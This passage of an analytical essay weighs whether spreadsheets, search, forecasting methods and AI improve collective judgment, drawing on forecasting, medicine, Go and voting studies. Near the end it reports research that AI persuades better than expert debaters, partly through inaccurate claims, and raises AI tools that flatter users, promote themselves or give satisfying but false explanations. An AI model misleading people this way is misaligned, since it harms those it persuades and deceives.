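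Heilemann and Stekler (2012), in *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, studied four leading forecasters from 1967 to 2010. On average, they missed the following year's growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Errors shrank in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned to their 1970s level. The pattern was similar after adjusting for how much growth varied, with only a small improvement in the middle decades. Two of the four forecasters failed to predict any of Germany's five recessions. The record for inflation was better, probably because inflation became steadier after the oil and wage shocks of the 1970s.

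Heilemann and Stekler also cite Victor Zarnowitz's finding that forecasts of American growth did not get more accurate between 1953 and 1989. D'Agostino and Whelan found that between 1992 and 2001 the Federal Reserve and commercial forecasters lost much of their advantage over very simple models. Universität Hamburg's *Has Macroeconomic Forecasting Changed after the Great Recession?* (2019) announced a later German comparison of forecasts by 14 institutions, which found little difference in the size of errors before and after the Great Recession.

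Computing power and economic data grew enormously over these decades. The economy may also have become harder to predict as countries traded more and finance became more complicated. If so, better tools may have kept forecasts from getting worse. But the adjustment for variability makes it hard to argue that larger swings in growth hid a big improvement in forecasters' skill.

### Project costs and share prices

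Choosing a fair starting point is harder for large building projects. Project-planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have compared the estimated and final costs of projects such as railways and bridges, and critics have disputed how to make the comparison.

Suppose a government approves a bridge at £100 million, adds a cycle path and wider foundations, signs a contract for £140 million and finally pays £150 million. The overrun is 50 per cent measured from approval but only 7 per cent from the contract. The first figure is better for judging the decision to approve the bridge, because it includes costs that the government should perhaps have foreseen. But using it means counting the cycle path as an error, although people may have wanted it and thought it worth the money. If governments announced estimates earlier, overruns would appear to rise even if nobody had become worse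 at estimating.

What-if analysis can improve an estimate, but a planner who wants a bridge built may prefer a low estimate, and a spreadsheet can produce that just as easily. A long record of overruns therefore reflects both calculation errors and deliberate optimism, and easier arithmetic is likely to reduce only the calculation errors.

Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov (2016) studied whether financial markets have become more informative by testing how well share prices predict companies' later profits. Suppose two companies now earn the same profit but one has a much higher share price. If the higher-priced company in such pairs usually earns more five years later, the prices contained information that helped investors decide where to put their money. If it doesn't, the difference in price was mostly noise. Prices will also look more informative if companies' profits become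 easier to predict.

Prices and forecasts can become more accurate about one future period and less accurate about another, so Olivier Dessaint, Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard looked separately at short-term and long-term forecasts. An analyst who can buy daily records of card payments may learn a lot about a shop's sales this month. If she now spends 30 hours a week on the next quarter instead of 20, she has ten fewer hours to consider whether people will still want the shop's products in five years. Her short-term forecasts may improve while her long-term ones get worse, and someone deciding whether to build a factory needs the long-term ones. This is another example of Simon's point about attention. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between her short-term and long-term forecasts.

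### Chess and Go

Board games avoid most of these difficulties. The rules have hardly changed, players want to win, and a computer that plays far better than any human can judge every move. Researchers can therefore judge a nineteenth-century game by today's standard.

Anthony Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) used a chess program to assess the quality of moves played over 125 years. Such programs estimate how good a position is for each player, usually in units worth one pawn. If the best available move would leave White ahead by 0.8 of a pawn, but she plays one that leaves her ahead by only 0.3, she loses 0.5. Averaging this loss over all her moves gives a score for her play, where zero is perfect by the program's standard.

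The score is better than a record of wins, because a player who wins half her games may be getting stronger along with her opponents. But some positions have one good move and others have ten, so players who like complicated positions will seem to make more mistakes. A player who is far ahead may also choose a safe move over the best one, which worsens her score but hardly affects her chance of winning. Comparing players in similar positions would correct for much of this. If chess play has improved over a long period, computers can't have caused any of the improvement that came before players began to use them.

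The Go record is more useful here because of when it changed. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) report that the quality of professional play changed little for decades and then improved after superhuman Go programs appeared. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, won its match against Lee Sedol in 2016. Go programs usually score a position by the chance of winning, so if Black plays a move that gives him a 57 per cent chance when the best move would give him 62 per cent, he loses 5 percentage points.

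By then professionals had been able to look up past games and play opponents online for years. Both made it easier to study what other people had done, but no human could reliably tell which of two strong moves was better. With the new programs, players could find out within seconds for any position.

Some of the improvement might be imitation of Go programs. A player who memorises a program's opening moves will score well when a similar program grades those moves, without necessarily understanding the game any better. This hardly matters for winning, because the programs are much stronger than people and their moves usually work. It matters more for judging whether players would do better in a position that neither they nor the program had studied.

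### What the better records have in common

The table sorts the records that have a clear direction.

| Record | Period | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal diseases that doctors missed, combined studies | 1960s to about 2000 | Improved |
| The same in Berlin | 1988–2008 | Improved |
| All discrepancies at autopsy, major or minor, in intensive care at one hospital | Three studies | Flat |
| Professional Go moves | Before and after superhuman programs | Flat, then improved |
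| Public knowledge, all American adults | 1989–2007 | Flat or slightly worse |
| Public knowledge, people with similar education | 1989–2007 | Worse |
| Predicting a recession a year ahead | 1992–2014 | Almost flat |
| German growth forecasts | 1967–2010 | Improved, then fell back |
| American forecasts compared with simple models | 1990s compared with earlier | Worse |

Doctors and Go players gained tools that could help answer the specific question they faced. A scan can show a tumour in a particular patient, and a program can compare two moves a player is considering. An economist with ten times as much data still has nothing that shows whether the economy will shrink next year. Access to information doesn't explain the differences between these fields, because economists gained at least as much of it as doctors. Nor does wanting to be right, since professional forecasters have their reputations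 at stake.

Economists also have fewer chances to learn than weather forecasters, who find out by the next day whether it rained. At the rate An and colleagues found, a country has a recession about once every eight years, so someone who forecasts for one country might see four or five in a career.

Doctors seem to have improved even as hospitals did fewer and fewer autopsies, which reveal mistakes doctors would otherwise never discover, so feedback alone doesn't explain the pattern. This suggests that better instruments made more difference than learning from errors, and that doctors might have improved faster if hospitals had kept doing autopsies.

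Neither improvement is clear evidence that general information technologies improve judgment. Engineers developed medical scanners to help doctors see inside patients, and programmers built Go programs to find good moves. Cheap computing, a general technology, helped make both possible, but someone first had to turn it into a tool for a particular decision. The market can supply such tools, as it did with scanners that hospitals were willing to buy. Voters could not have bought a comparable tool for determining which party would govern better, even if they had wanted one.

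## What deliberate effort added

Purpose-built tools such as medical scanners and Go programs are only one kind of targeted effort. The best way to see what such effort adds is to compare people who have the same technology, where only some have also worked on their judgment.

### Why computers were slow to pay off

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had been buying computers for years, yet output per worker was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists call this the *productivity paradox*.

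One influential explanation is that computers raise productivity only after complementary investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, note that economic historians have linked the same paradox to earlier technologies such as steam power and electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the machines to suit the work.

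Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week, and their firm buys a computer system for planning production. For a year, ten of them rearrange the workshop and write new procedures. Output falls to 900 chairs a week, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because nobody counts the value of the new layout and procedures. The next year all 100 go back to making chairs, and output rises to 1,150. The statistics now exaggerate the improvement, because part of it is the return on the uncounted work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

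Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied this idea to American data on *total factor productivity*, an economy's output from a given amount of labour and capital. After they allowed for uncounted investment connected with computers and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. In a 2018 working paper, they had put the gap at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004 and found that software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. These figures come from a model, since firms don't publish accounts of the time they spend reorganising.

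Productivity is also an indirect measure of decision quality. A firm that replaces its typists with word processors becomes more productive even if its managers' decisions don't improve.

### Firms that use data to decide

Studies of *data-driven decision making* come closer, because they measure whether managers collect data and use it to guide their choices. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, in *Strength in Numbers*, found that firms that did so were more productive than their other investments and use of computers would predict, by 5 to 6 per cent according to a summary of the paper. *Data in Action*, a US Census Bureau working paper on more than 18,000 factories, found that value added was 3 per cent higher at those that adopted the practice between 2005 and 2010.

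Well-run firms may be the first to adopt new practices. *The Uneven Rise of Data-Driven Decision Making*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that the share of American factories using data to make decisions rose from 11 to 30 per cent between 2005 and 2010, mainly among larger factories with more computers and more graduates. Suppose well-managed factories are 4 per cent more productive than others, whether or not they use data this way. If 60 per cent of adopters are well managed and only 30 per cent of the rest are, adopters will be about 1.2 per cent more productive on average even if using data achieves nothing.

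Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The Power of Prediction*, tried to deal with this problem in a study of over 30,000 factories. They found that factories using *predictive analytics*, statistical models that forecast things like demand, were 1 to 3 per cent more productive, which was worth $464,000 to $918,000 a year in sales for each factory. The difference remained after they allowed for many other management practices, and productivity rose only after factories adopted the models.

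The researchers also used the fact that governments require some factories to collect data, which makes it easier to start forecasting. If these rules affect productivity only by encouraging forecasting, researchers can use them to separate the effect of forecasting from that of good management. The assumption could be wrong, since a rule that forces a factory to record its pollution may also force it to buy new equipment. But together with the timing, the result makes it likely that forecasting caused at least part of the gain in productivity.

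More than 70 per cent of the factories already used some predictive analytics in 2010. Almost all the gains went to those that had also invested heavily in computers beforehand, employed many educated workers, or had a production process designed for a steady, efficient flow. These are mostly complementary investments that firms made to earn more money, rather than targeted efforts to improve judgment. To that extent the findings support the default argument. However, many factories bought the models and got nothing from them, and five years was often too short for them to catch up.

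Early industrial AI followed a similar course. In a preliminary draft of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that American factories making more use of AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with a 1.33 per cent fall in productivity. They estimate a loss of about 44 per cent for factories whose decision to adopt depended on having the right skills. Early adopters that survived grew faster later, but they may have been the better-run factories.

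McElheran and colleagues think these losses were real and not just a fault in the statistics, because stocks of half-finished goods also rose. About half of the loss at older factories came from giving up management practices that had worked. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a factory's size and the way it managed production predicted whether it used AI, but its earlier productivity did not.

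### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, while firms rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade over forty years, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Their measure compares predicted and actual departures from normal conditions, so nobody can score well by always predicting average weather. Economists' growth forecasts did not improve as steadily.

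Faster computers were essential to weather forecasting. Scientists proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics around 1900, but could not solve the full equations until supercomputers arrived in the 1970s. By 2015 forecasting centres were solving them at about half a billion points at each time step. They could also run a forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 14 of 20 runs, for example, the chance of rain is roughly 70 per cent.

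Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, and satellites provide observations where there are few weather stations. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be clearly worse than northern ones, but the gap largely closed after 1999. Satellites had been producing huge amounts of data since the 1980s, but forecasters could not close the gap until they had a method for finding the starting conditions that best fit observations made at different places and times. Researchers spent more than ten years developing one, and the main European forecasting centre began using it in 1997.

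Routine checking shows weather forecasters where to improve. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe was badly wrong. Researchers traced much of the error to winds over the tropical eastern Pacific, where observations were few. When they reran the forecast with that region corrected, the error over Europe fell by about half. An economist who misses a recession cannot similarly rerun the economy with one fact changed.

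Weather forecasting owes its success to cheap computing and decades of work on a single problem. But better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions. Forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead in 2012, but mayors and families still had to decide what to do.

### Training people to forecast politics

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament to find out how accurately people could forecast events such as the fall of a government. Five university-based teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project won.

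The tournament used the *Brier score*, which measures the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If a question has two possible outcomes and someone gives one of them probability p, the score is:

2 × (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who says an event is 90 per cent likely scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so overconfidence can lead to a much worse score.

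*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Everyone took part through a website, so the control group had the same general information technologies as the others.

The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members could share news and criticise each other's reasons. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

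| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, compared with untrained people working alone, trained people working alone had scores 8 per cent lower (lower is better), untrained teams 18 per cent lower and trained teams 28 per cent lower. Training did not help teams in the first or last week, but it had helped at every stage in the first year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the project for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent each year.

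The project put the best 2 per cent of the first year's volunteers, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. Their lead would have shrunk in the second year if they had mostly been lucky, but it did not. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Because the project did not choose them at random, it is hard to say how much of their lead came from talent, teammates or effort.

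The largest single gain came from the way the project combined people's forecasts. According to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, training and teamwork each improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent, while a better formula added 35 per cent compared with a simple average. The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It also made the combined forecast more extreme, which one can do by replacing the average p with:

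pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average forecast of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. This makes sense when people with different evidence all think an event is likely, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. Raising the forecast would be a mistake if they had all read the same article, for the same reason that shared sources weaken Condorcet's majority.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared the project's forecasts with those of a *prediction market*, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. The market was more accurate than a simple average of people's forecasts but less accurate than the teams' forecasts when a good formula was used to combine them.

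A later analysis, *Bias, Information, Noise*, separated three ways to improve a forecast: removing consistent error, using more of the relevant information, and reducing *noise*, the random variation in people's judgments. Noise reduction was a key driver of the project's accuracy, according to 2023 slides from the business school INSEAD. Search engines mainly help people find more information, so they probably would not reduce noise on their own.

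The volunteers were unusual. All had a degree, and 83 per cent were men. They chose which questions to answer, and those questions had deadlines and clear answers, unlike most questions governments have to decide. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project beat a market of professional intelligence analysts, who had secret information, by 25 or 30 per cent.

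Even good methods can do badly on a particular question. In 2011 the project asked whether fighting in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed without a death. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

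Chang and colleagues note that few organisations had adopted the available methods for reducing bias. Cost can't be the reason, because an hour's training is cheap. Perhaps managers don't know how inaccurate their own forecasts are, or would rather nobody measured their accuracy.

### Computer advice for doctors

*Clinical decision support* is software that checks a patient's record and gives advice, such as a warning that two medicines may react badly together. It doesn't rely on the patient knowing which symptoms to mention or the doctor thinking to look something up.

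The average benefit is still modest. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites a 2020 analysis of 122 studies in which the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 5.8 percentage points. If 60 of 100 patients would have received it anyway, the software raises the number to about 66. A review ten years earlier found a gain of less than 5 points, so the systems had hardly become more effective. In the 30 trials in the 2020 analysis that recorded clinical results, the share of patients reaching recommended targets, such as a safe blood pressure, typically rose by 3 points.

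*Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* reviewed trials published up to January 2010, counting a trial as successful if at least half of the relevant outcomes improved significantly. Of the 48 trials that measured the care patients received, 25 were successful. Of the 36 that measured effects on patients, usually through indirect signs such as blood tests, only 11 were. Some of the unsuccessful trials may have tested useful systems but been too small to show a significant improvement.

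Even a correct warning improves a patient's health only if the doctor reads it, agrees with it and changes the treatment, and the patient follows the new treatment. A doctor who sees fifty warnings a day may start dismissing them unread. The review of antimicrobial prescribing cites an analysis of 162 trials in which the more successful systems tended to advise patients as well as doctors and to require doctors to give a reason for overriding the advice.

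### Rules for Wikipedia and Community Notes

Wikipedia began in 2001. Under its basic rules, an article should contain only claims that readers can check in published sources. Editors may not add their own research, and they should describe disagreements between reliable sources fairly. The site keeps old versions of each article and gives editors a separate page for arguing about it. Drexler had also wanted old versions to be kept and criticism to be attached.

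The ability to undo changes may matter as much as the rules. On an ordinary forum, someone can post a false claim in a minute, and a critic may need half an hour to refute it. On Wikipedia, an editor who notices that the claim has no source can remove it in seconds. This removes much of the advantage that free publishing gives careless authors. It works less well for articles that few people watch, and it can't correct a mistake that the published sources share. Wikipedia improved schoolwork in the Malawi trial, which gives some reason to think the rules produce something useful.

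Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write short corrections to other people's posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the public sees it only if raters who have usually disagreed on past notes agree that this one is helpful.

Suppose that volunteers fall into two camps. One likes the corrections and approves 90 per cent of accurate notes and 60 per cent of inaccurate ones. The other approves 40 per cent of accurate notes and 5 per cent of inaccurate ones. Given 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate notes, the first camp alone would approve 90 accurate notes and 60 inaccurate ones. If both camps have to approve a note and they judge independently, the public sees 36 accurate notes and three inaccurate ones. The share of visible notes that are accurate rises from 60 to 92 per cent, but 64 accurate notes never appear.

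The real system seems to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Allen and colleagues (2024) examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that nearly all were accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that people shared posts much less once a note was attached. However, the reduction over a post's whole life was far smaller, because most sharing happens early and notes take time to be approved. Most proposed notes never appear. A note that both camps support can still be wrong, since both can believe the same mistake, and an accurate note on a divisive subject may never get enough support.

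### Rebutting conspiracy theories and informing voters

Looking things up with a chatbot improved people's political knowledge no more than using a search engine did. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) instead instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue against conspiracy theories that people believed. More than 2,000 Americans each described a theory and the evidence that convinced them, and the chatbot argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later.

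This is a surprisingly large change, because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and so facts wouldn't change them. It is also evidence against strong versions of the theory of motivated reasoning. In a follow-up, Costello and colleagues found that the chatbot had to use facts and evidence to persuade people. In another, they found that a chatbot told to argue for conspiracy theories increased belief in them about as much as one told to argue against them reduced it.

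The benefit therefore depended on someone choosing to use the tool to challenge false beliefs. People who are sure that a government faked a moon landing rarely ask for the best case against their view, and a company whose customers prefer agreement has little reason to offer it. A trial in which researchers pay people to have the conversation can't show how many would choose to have it unpaid.

Efforts to inform voters have been less successful. Charities and aid agencies often tell people how their politicians have performed, hoping voters will remove the bad ones. In the first Metaketa project, Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries, including Mexico, Uganda and Benin. They agreed in advance how to combine the results, which prevented anyone from reporting only the trials that worked. Overall, they found no evidence that these campaigns changed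 how people voted.

The researchers analysed good and bad news separately, so the two could not have cancelled each other out. Some voters may have distrusted the source or cared more about a candidate's party than about performance. Others may have learned little. A voter who already expects the mayor to waste a fifth of the budget has no reason to change her vote when she reads in a leaflet that the figure was 22 per cent.

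The null result applies to ordinary campaigns by groups outside politics, usually run once before an election. A newspaper that reported the same facts every week, or a rival candidate who repeated them, might have more effect. Still, the campaigns were deliberate attempts to improve decisions, and they gave voters relevant facts at the right time. But they gave voters no additional reason to use those facts and no way to find out later whether they had chosen well.

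### Failures that people forget

The known successes probably make deliberate effort look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 100 groups build tools to improve judgment and ten succeed. If people remember all ten successes but only one in five of the failures, they will remember 28 tools and think that more than a third of them worked. CritLink, which added criticism to web pages, is unusual among the failures because someone recorded what happened to it.

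This *survivorship bias* affects some of the evidence more than the rest. The Metaketa researchers planned to publish their results whatever they were, and the reviews of clinical software include many failures. The Good Judgment Project is well known because it beat four other teams, so its margin of victory may be partly luck. Its estimates of the effects of training and teamwork are less prone to this bias because they come from comparing randomly assigned people within the project.

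The successes also cluster where people can score the results. Forecasters know whether it rained, and a hospital can count how many patients received the recommended drug. Scoring helps people improve and lets others see the improvement. Without it, a method that modestly improved diplomats' judgment might go unnoticed for decades, and a useless one might survive as long because diplomats liked the training. The record is therefore weak evidence that effort fails where results can't be scored, but it also gives little reason to assume that effort works there.

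### Whether Wikipedia supports the default argument

Volunteers built Wikipedia because they wanted an accurate encyclopaedia and the web had made publishing and collaboration nearly free. Nobody planned it as a policy for improving society's judgment. Someone who expects AI to improve reasoning by default could reasonably cite Wikipedia as support. Cheaper technology also makes targeted effort easier, and volunteers may do the work without a foundation or government asking them to.

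Wikipedia's volunteers spent years writing and enforcing rules to make information more reliable. That is targeted effort, even though no central body directed it. Ordinary market demand did not pay for it, since Wikipedia is free, carries no advertising and depends on donations. The companies that sold encyclopaedias mostly lost their customers to it. Wikipedia is therefore evidence against the claim that the market will supply good reasoning tools, and for the weaker claim that someone will supply them.

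The weaker claim is less reassuring, because one success does not show how often such volunteers appear. The web still has only one general reference work of Wikipedia's size and reach. Community Notes may be a better example of what the market can produce, since a company built it into a commercial product. But unpaid volunteers write and rate the notes, and the company can change the rules or close the system at any time.

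## How far the record predicts the effect of AI

The record of spreadsheets, the web, search engines and social media can help predict the effect of AI only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter. Planners call this kind of prediction *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster starts with similar past cases rather than the details of the new one, looks at how they turned out, and then adjusts for any clear difference between them and the new case.

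The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, often illustrated it with a textbook he had helped write for Israeli schools. After a year of work, the team guessed that the book would take about two more years. One member then recalled that roughly 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team finished the book eight years later.

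Predicting from past cases works best when there are many of them and they turned out as they did for separate reasons. This record has only four, and they are closely connected. A search engine is of little use without the web. Social media reached many of the same people over the same networks, and advertisers paid for both search and social media. If voters ignored all this information because one vote rarely decides an election, the four results share a cause and are closer to one observation than to four.

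This connection doesn't always weaken the prediction. If AI reaches the same voters on the same phones and depends on the same advertisers, it is arguably part of the same episode. Whatever limited the earlier technologies would then probably limit AI too.

### Four failures, one failure or several successes

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple rule for estimating the chance of success from a few cases. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

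(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every underlying success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely at the start, and that the cases are independent once that rate is fixed. With no cases, it gives a 1 in 2 chance of success. Here, "success" means clearly improving collective decisions without much targeted effort. The table shows how the estimate changes with the way cases are counted.

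| What counts as a case | Successes | Cases | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four technologies, all failures | 0 | 4 | 1 in 6 |
| Spreadsheets, and the three online technologies together, both failures | 0 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| One long episode, a failure | 0 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| Each of the four technologies, with the web a success because it made life insurance cheaper | 1 | 4 | 1 in 3 |
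| Four markets: fish, soybeans and life insurance as successes, online share trading as a failure | 3 | 4 | 2 in 3 |

All these counts are defensible, though the last one includes mobile phones and village kiosks. The label "failure" is also doubtful, because nobody has shown whether search engines improved elections. The estimate depends on the starting assumption too, and a common alternative, which treats very high and very low success rates as more likely, lowers it from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10.

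The record is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will improve judgment by default. It can't justify confidence that AI will fail, or 95 per cent confidence that it will succeed, which under Laplace's rule would take 18 successes in a row. Anyone that sure of success needs a reason to think AI is different from the earlier technologies.

### Why AI might repeat the pattern

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that people should compare large models with earlier ways of organising information, such as print, markets and bureaucracies, instead of thinking of them as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Like a price, the chatbot's answer is a useful summary that leaves out most of what went into it.

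On this view, models are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about new ones. That would be a serious limit, because governments most need help with unfamiliar problems, such as a new disease or weapon.

Farrell and his co-authors also point out that earlier technologies needed institutions to limit their harm, such as editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. People had to work for a long time to establish these. So even if print greatly improved what societies know, it isn't a clear example of a technology improving judgment by default.

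The description of models as summaries has held up less well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI could do research and analysis in half an hour that would take an experienced human forecaster a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question, which a library catalogue can't do. But the argument about institutions doesn't depend on whether models can reason. A town that receives an excellent analysis of its flood wall still needs some way to tell it from one that only looks excellent and that a cement company paid for.

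In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that information mostly connects people, and that a false story can do this as well as a true one. He criticizes what he calls the naive view of information, that gathering more of it leads to truth and so to wisdom. One of his examples is *The Hammer of the Witches*, a fifteenth-century manual for witch-hunters that printing helped spread across Europe. He gives much of the credit for modern science to institutions that look for and correct their own mistakes.

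Critics can fairly reply that hardly anyone holds the naive view so simply. A more careful optimist would say that easily available information helps on average and over a long period, and a popular book about witches doesn't refute that. Printing also spread the arguments against witch trials, and scientists could not have corrected each other nearly so quickly without it. Harari accepts that printing helped science, so he and the optimist disagree mainly about how much depended on the institutions. He also thinks that AI differs from print because it can make decisions and produce ideas itself. His history therefore supports comparing AI with earlier technologies, though that difference is a reason to be careful with the comparison.

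Lukas Finnveden gives a more direct reason to expect little from better tools alone. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, he argues that societies already judge worse than their technology allows. Evidence and skilled labour are scarce, but political and self-serving motives also distort what people believe, and better technology won't automatically remove those motives. For example, a minister who doesn't want to hear that a railway will go over budget can ignore the warning whether it comes from an AI or an accountant. Finnveden's argument also fits the fact that most organisations haven't adopted an hour of training that makes forecasts more accurate.

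Finnveden thinks that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough, but that those who reason badly also find it hard to see which methods are reliable. Both good and bad judgment could therefore reinforce themselves. If he is right, the outcome may depend heavily on which tools people trust first.

### Why AI might be different

Earlier technologies mainly gave people access to material and helped them find it. AI can also do some of the reasoning. A resident who can't read a flood map can ask whether her own house is at risk, get an answer in her first language, and keep asking until she understands what a hundred-year flood is. AI can therefore help with understanding, a step between a flood map and a flood wall where many people get stuck. Professional Go players improved right after they gained this kind of help, not right after they gained access to old games.

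The trials in which chatbots did no better than search engines are a reason for caution, but they tested general chatbots using models from 2024. Unlike spreadsheets or search engines, AI can now do much of the programming and design needed to build more specialised tools.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in 2026, sets out how this might change what holds such tools back. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was the quality of the models. Now many useful tools would probably work with existing models, but nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more of that effort, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build good tools quickly. The main obstacles will then be:

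- *Computing power*, because automated research may need a lot of it, which favours rich companies and governments.
- *Adoption and trust*, because an excellent tool achieves nothing if people don't use it or rely on a worse one.
- *Ground truth*, meaning a way to tell whether an answer is right. Coding assistants improved quickly partly because a program either works or it doesn't.

Cheaper development could save some tools that would otherwise disappear. CritLink, for example, had too few users to justify its upkeep. If AI had cut that cost by 90 per cent, it would have needed only a tenth as many users. This is an advantage over the earlier technologies, and it makes the default argument more plausible as a claim about which tools will exist.

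The record gives much less support to the claim that people will decide better. Trust and feedback were already the weak points when people used search engines and spreadsheets, and Forethought expects them to become more important. A trusted but mediocre tool could become hard to replace, particularly if it recommends itself and criticises its rivals. Where nobody can check the answers, developers might train a system to give satisfying explanations instead of true ones. Forethought worries about this least for forecasting, where events eventually show whether the answer was right, and most for philosophical problems such as whether a digital mind is conscious.

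Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, believes that this imbalance has already appeared. AI is faster and cheaper than human thinkers and has more knowledge than any one of them, but Dai finds it surprisingly unhelpful outside areas such as mathematics and coding. He still can't rely on it to tell him whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable. He thinks this is because developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Progress is therefore faster in fields with quick, cheap feedback, among which he includes manipulating people, than in philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics.

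One person replied that models are weak at monitoring their own reasoning, but that this has been improving and developers have several ways to improve it further. Another argued that society mainly needs to trace where claims came from, collect the best arguments on each side and decide which witnesses to discount. AI might do these more ordinary tasks well without any progress in philosophy. But the same person thought most of the problem may be getting people to want an accurate answer at all, which is close to Downs's point about voters.

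Dai's explanation matches the earlier record quite well, since medicine and weather forecasting improved more than predictions of recessions. His example seems likely to become outdated, however, because checking a paper's calculations and sources partly means finding definite mistakes. It is much harder to tell whether a model has given good advice about a war that might last ten years.

### An AI that argues better than people

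AI could also do more harm than its predecessors. Social media distributed arguments that people had written, but a chatbot can write a new one in answer to each person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

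| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

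AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups and versions of the AI, persuasiveness rose closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and less closely with the number of accurate ones.

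Participants were about as likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when its claims were mostly true as when they were often false. They also reported learning as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A campaign that buys a persuasive AI may therefore have little reason to choose an honest one. The campaign would quickly find out whether the AI was winning votes or donations, but the people the AI misled might never find out that it had misled them.

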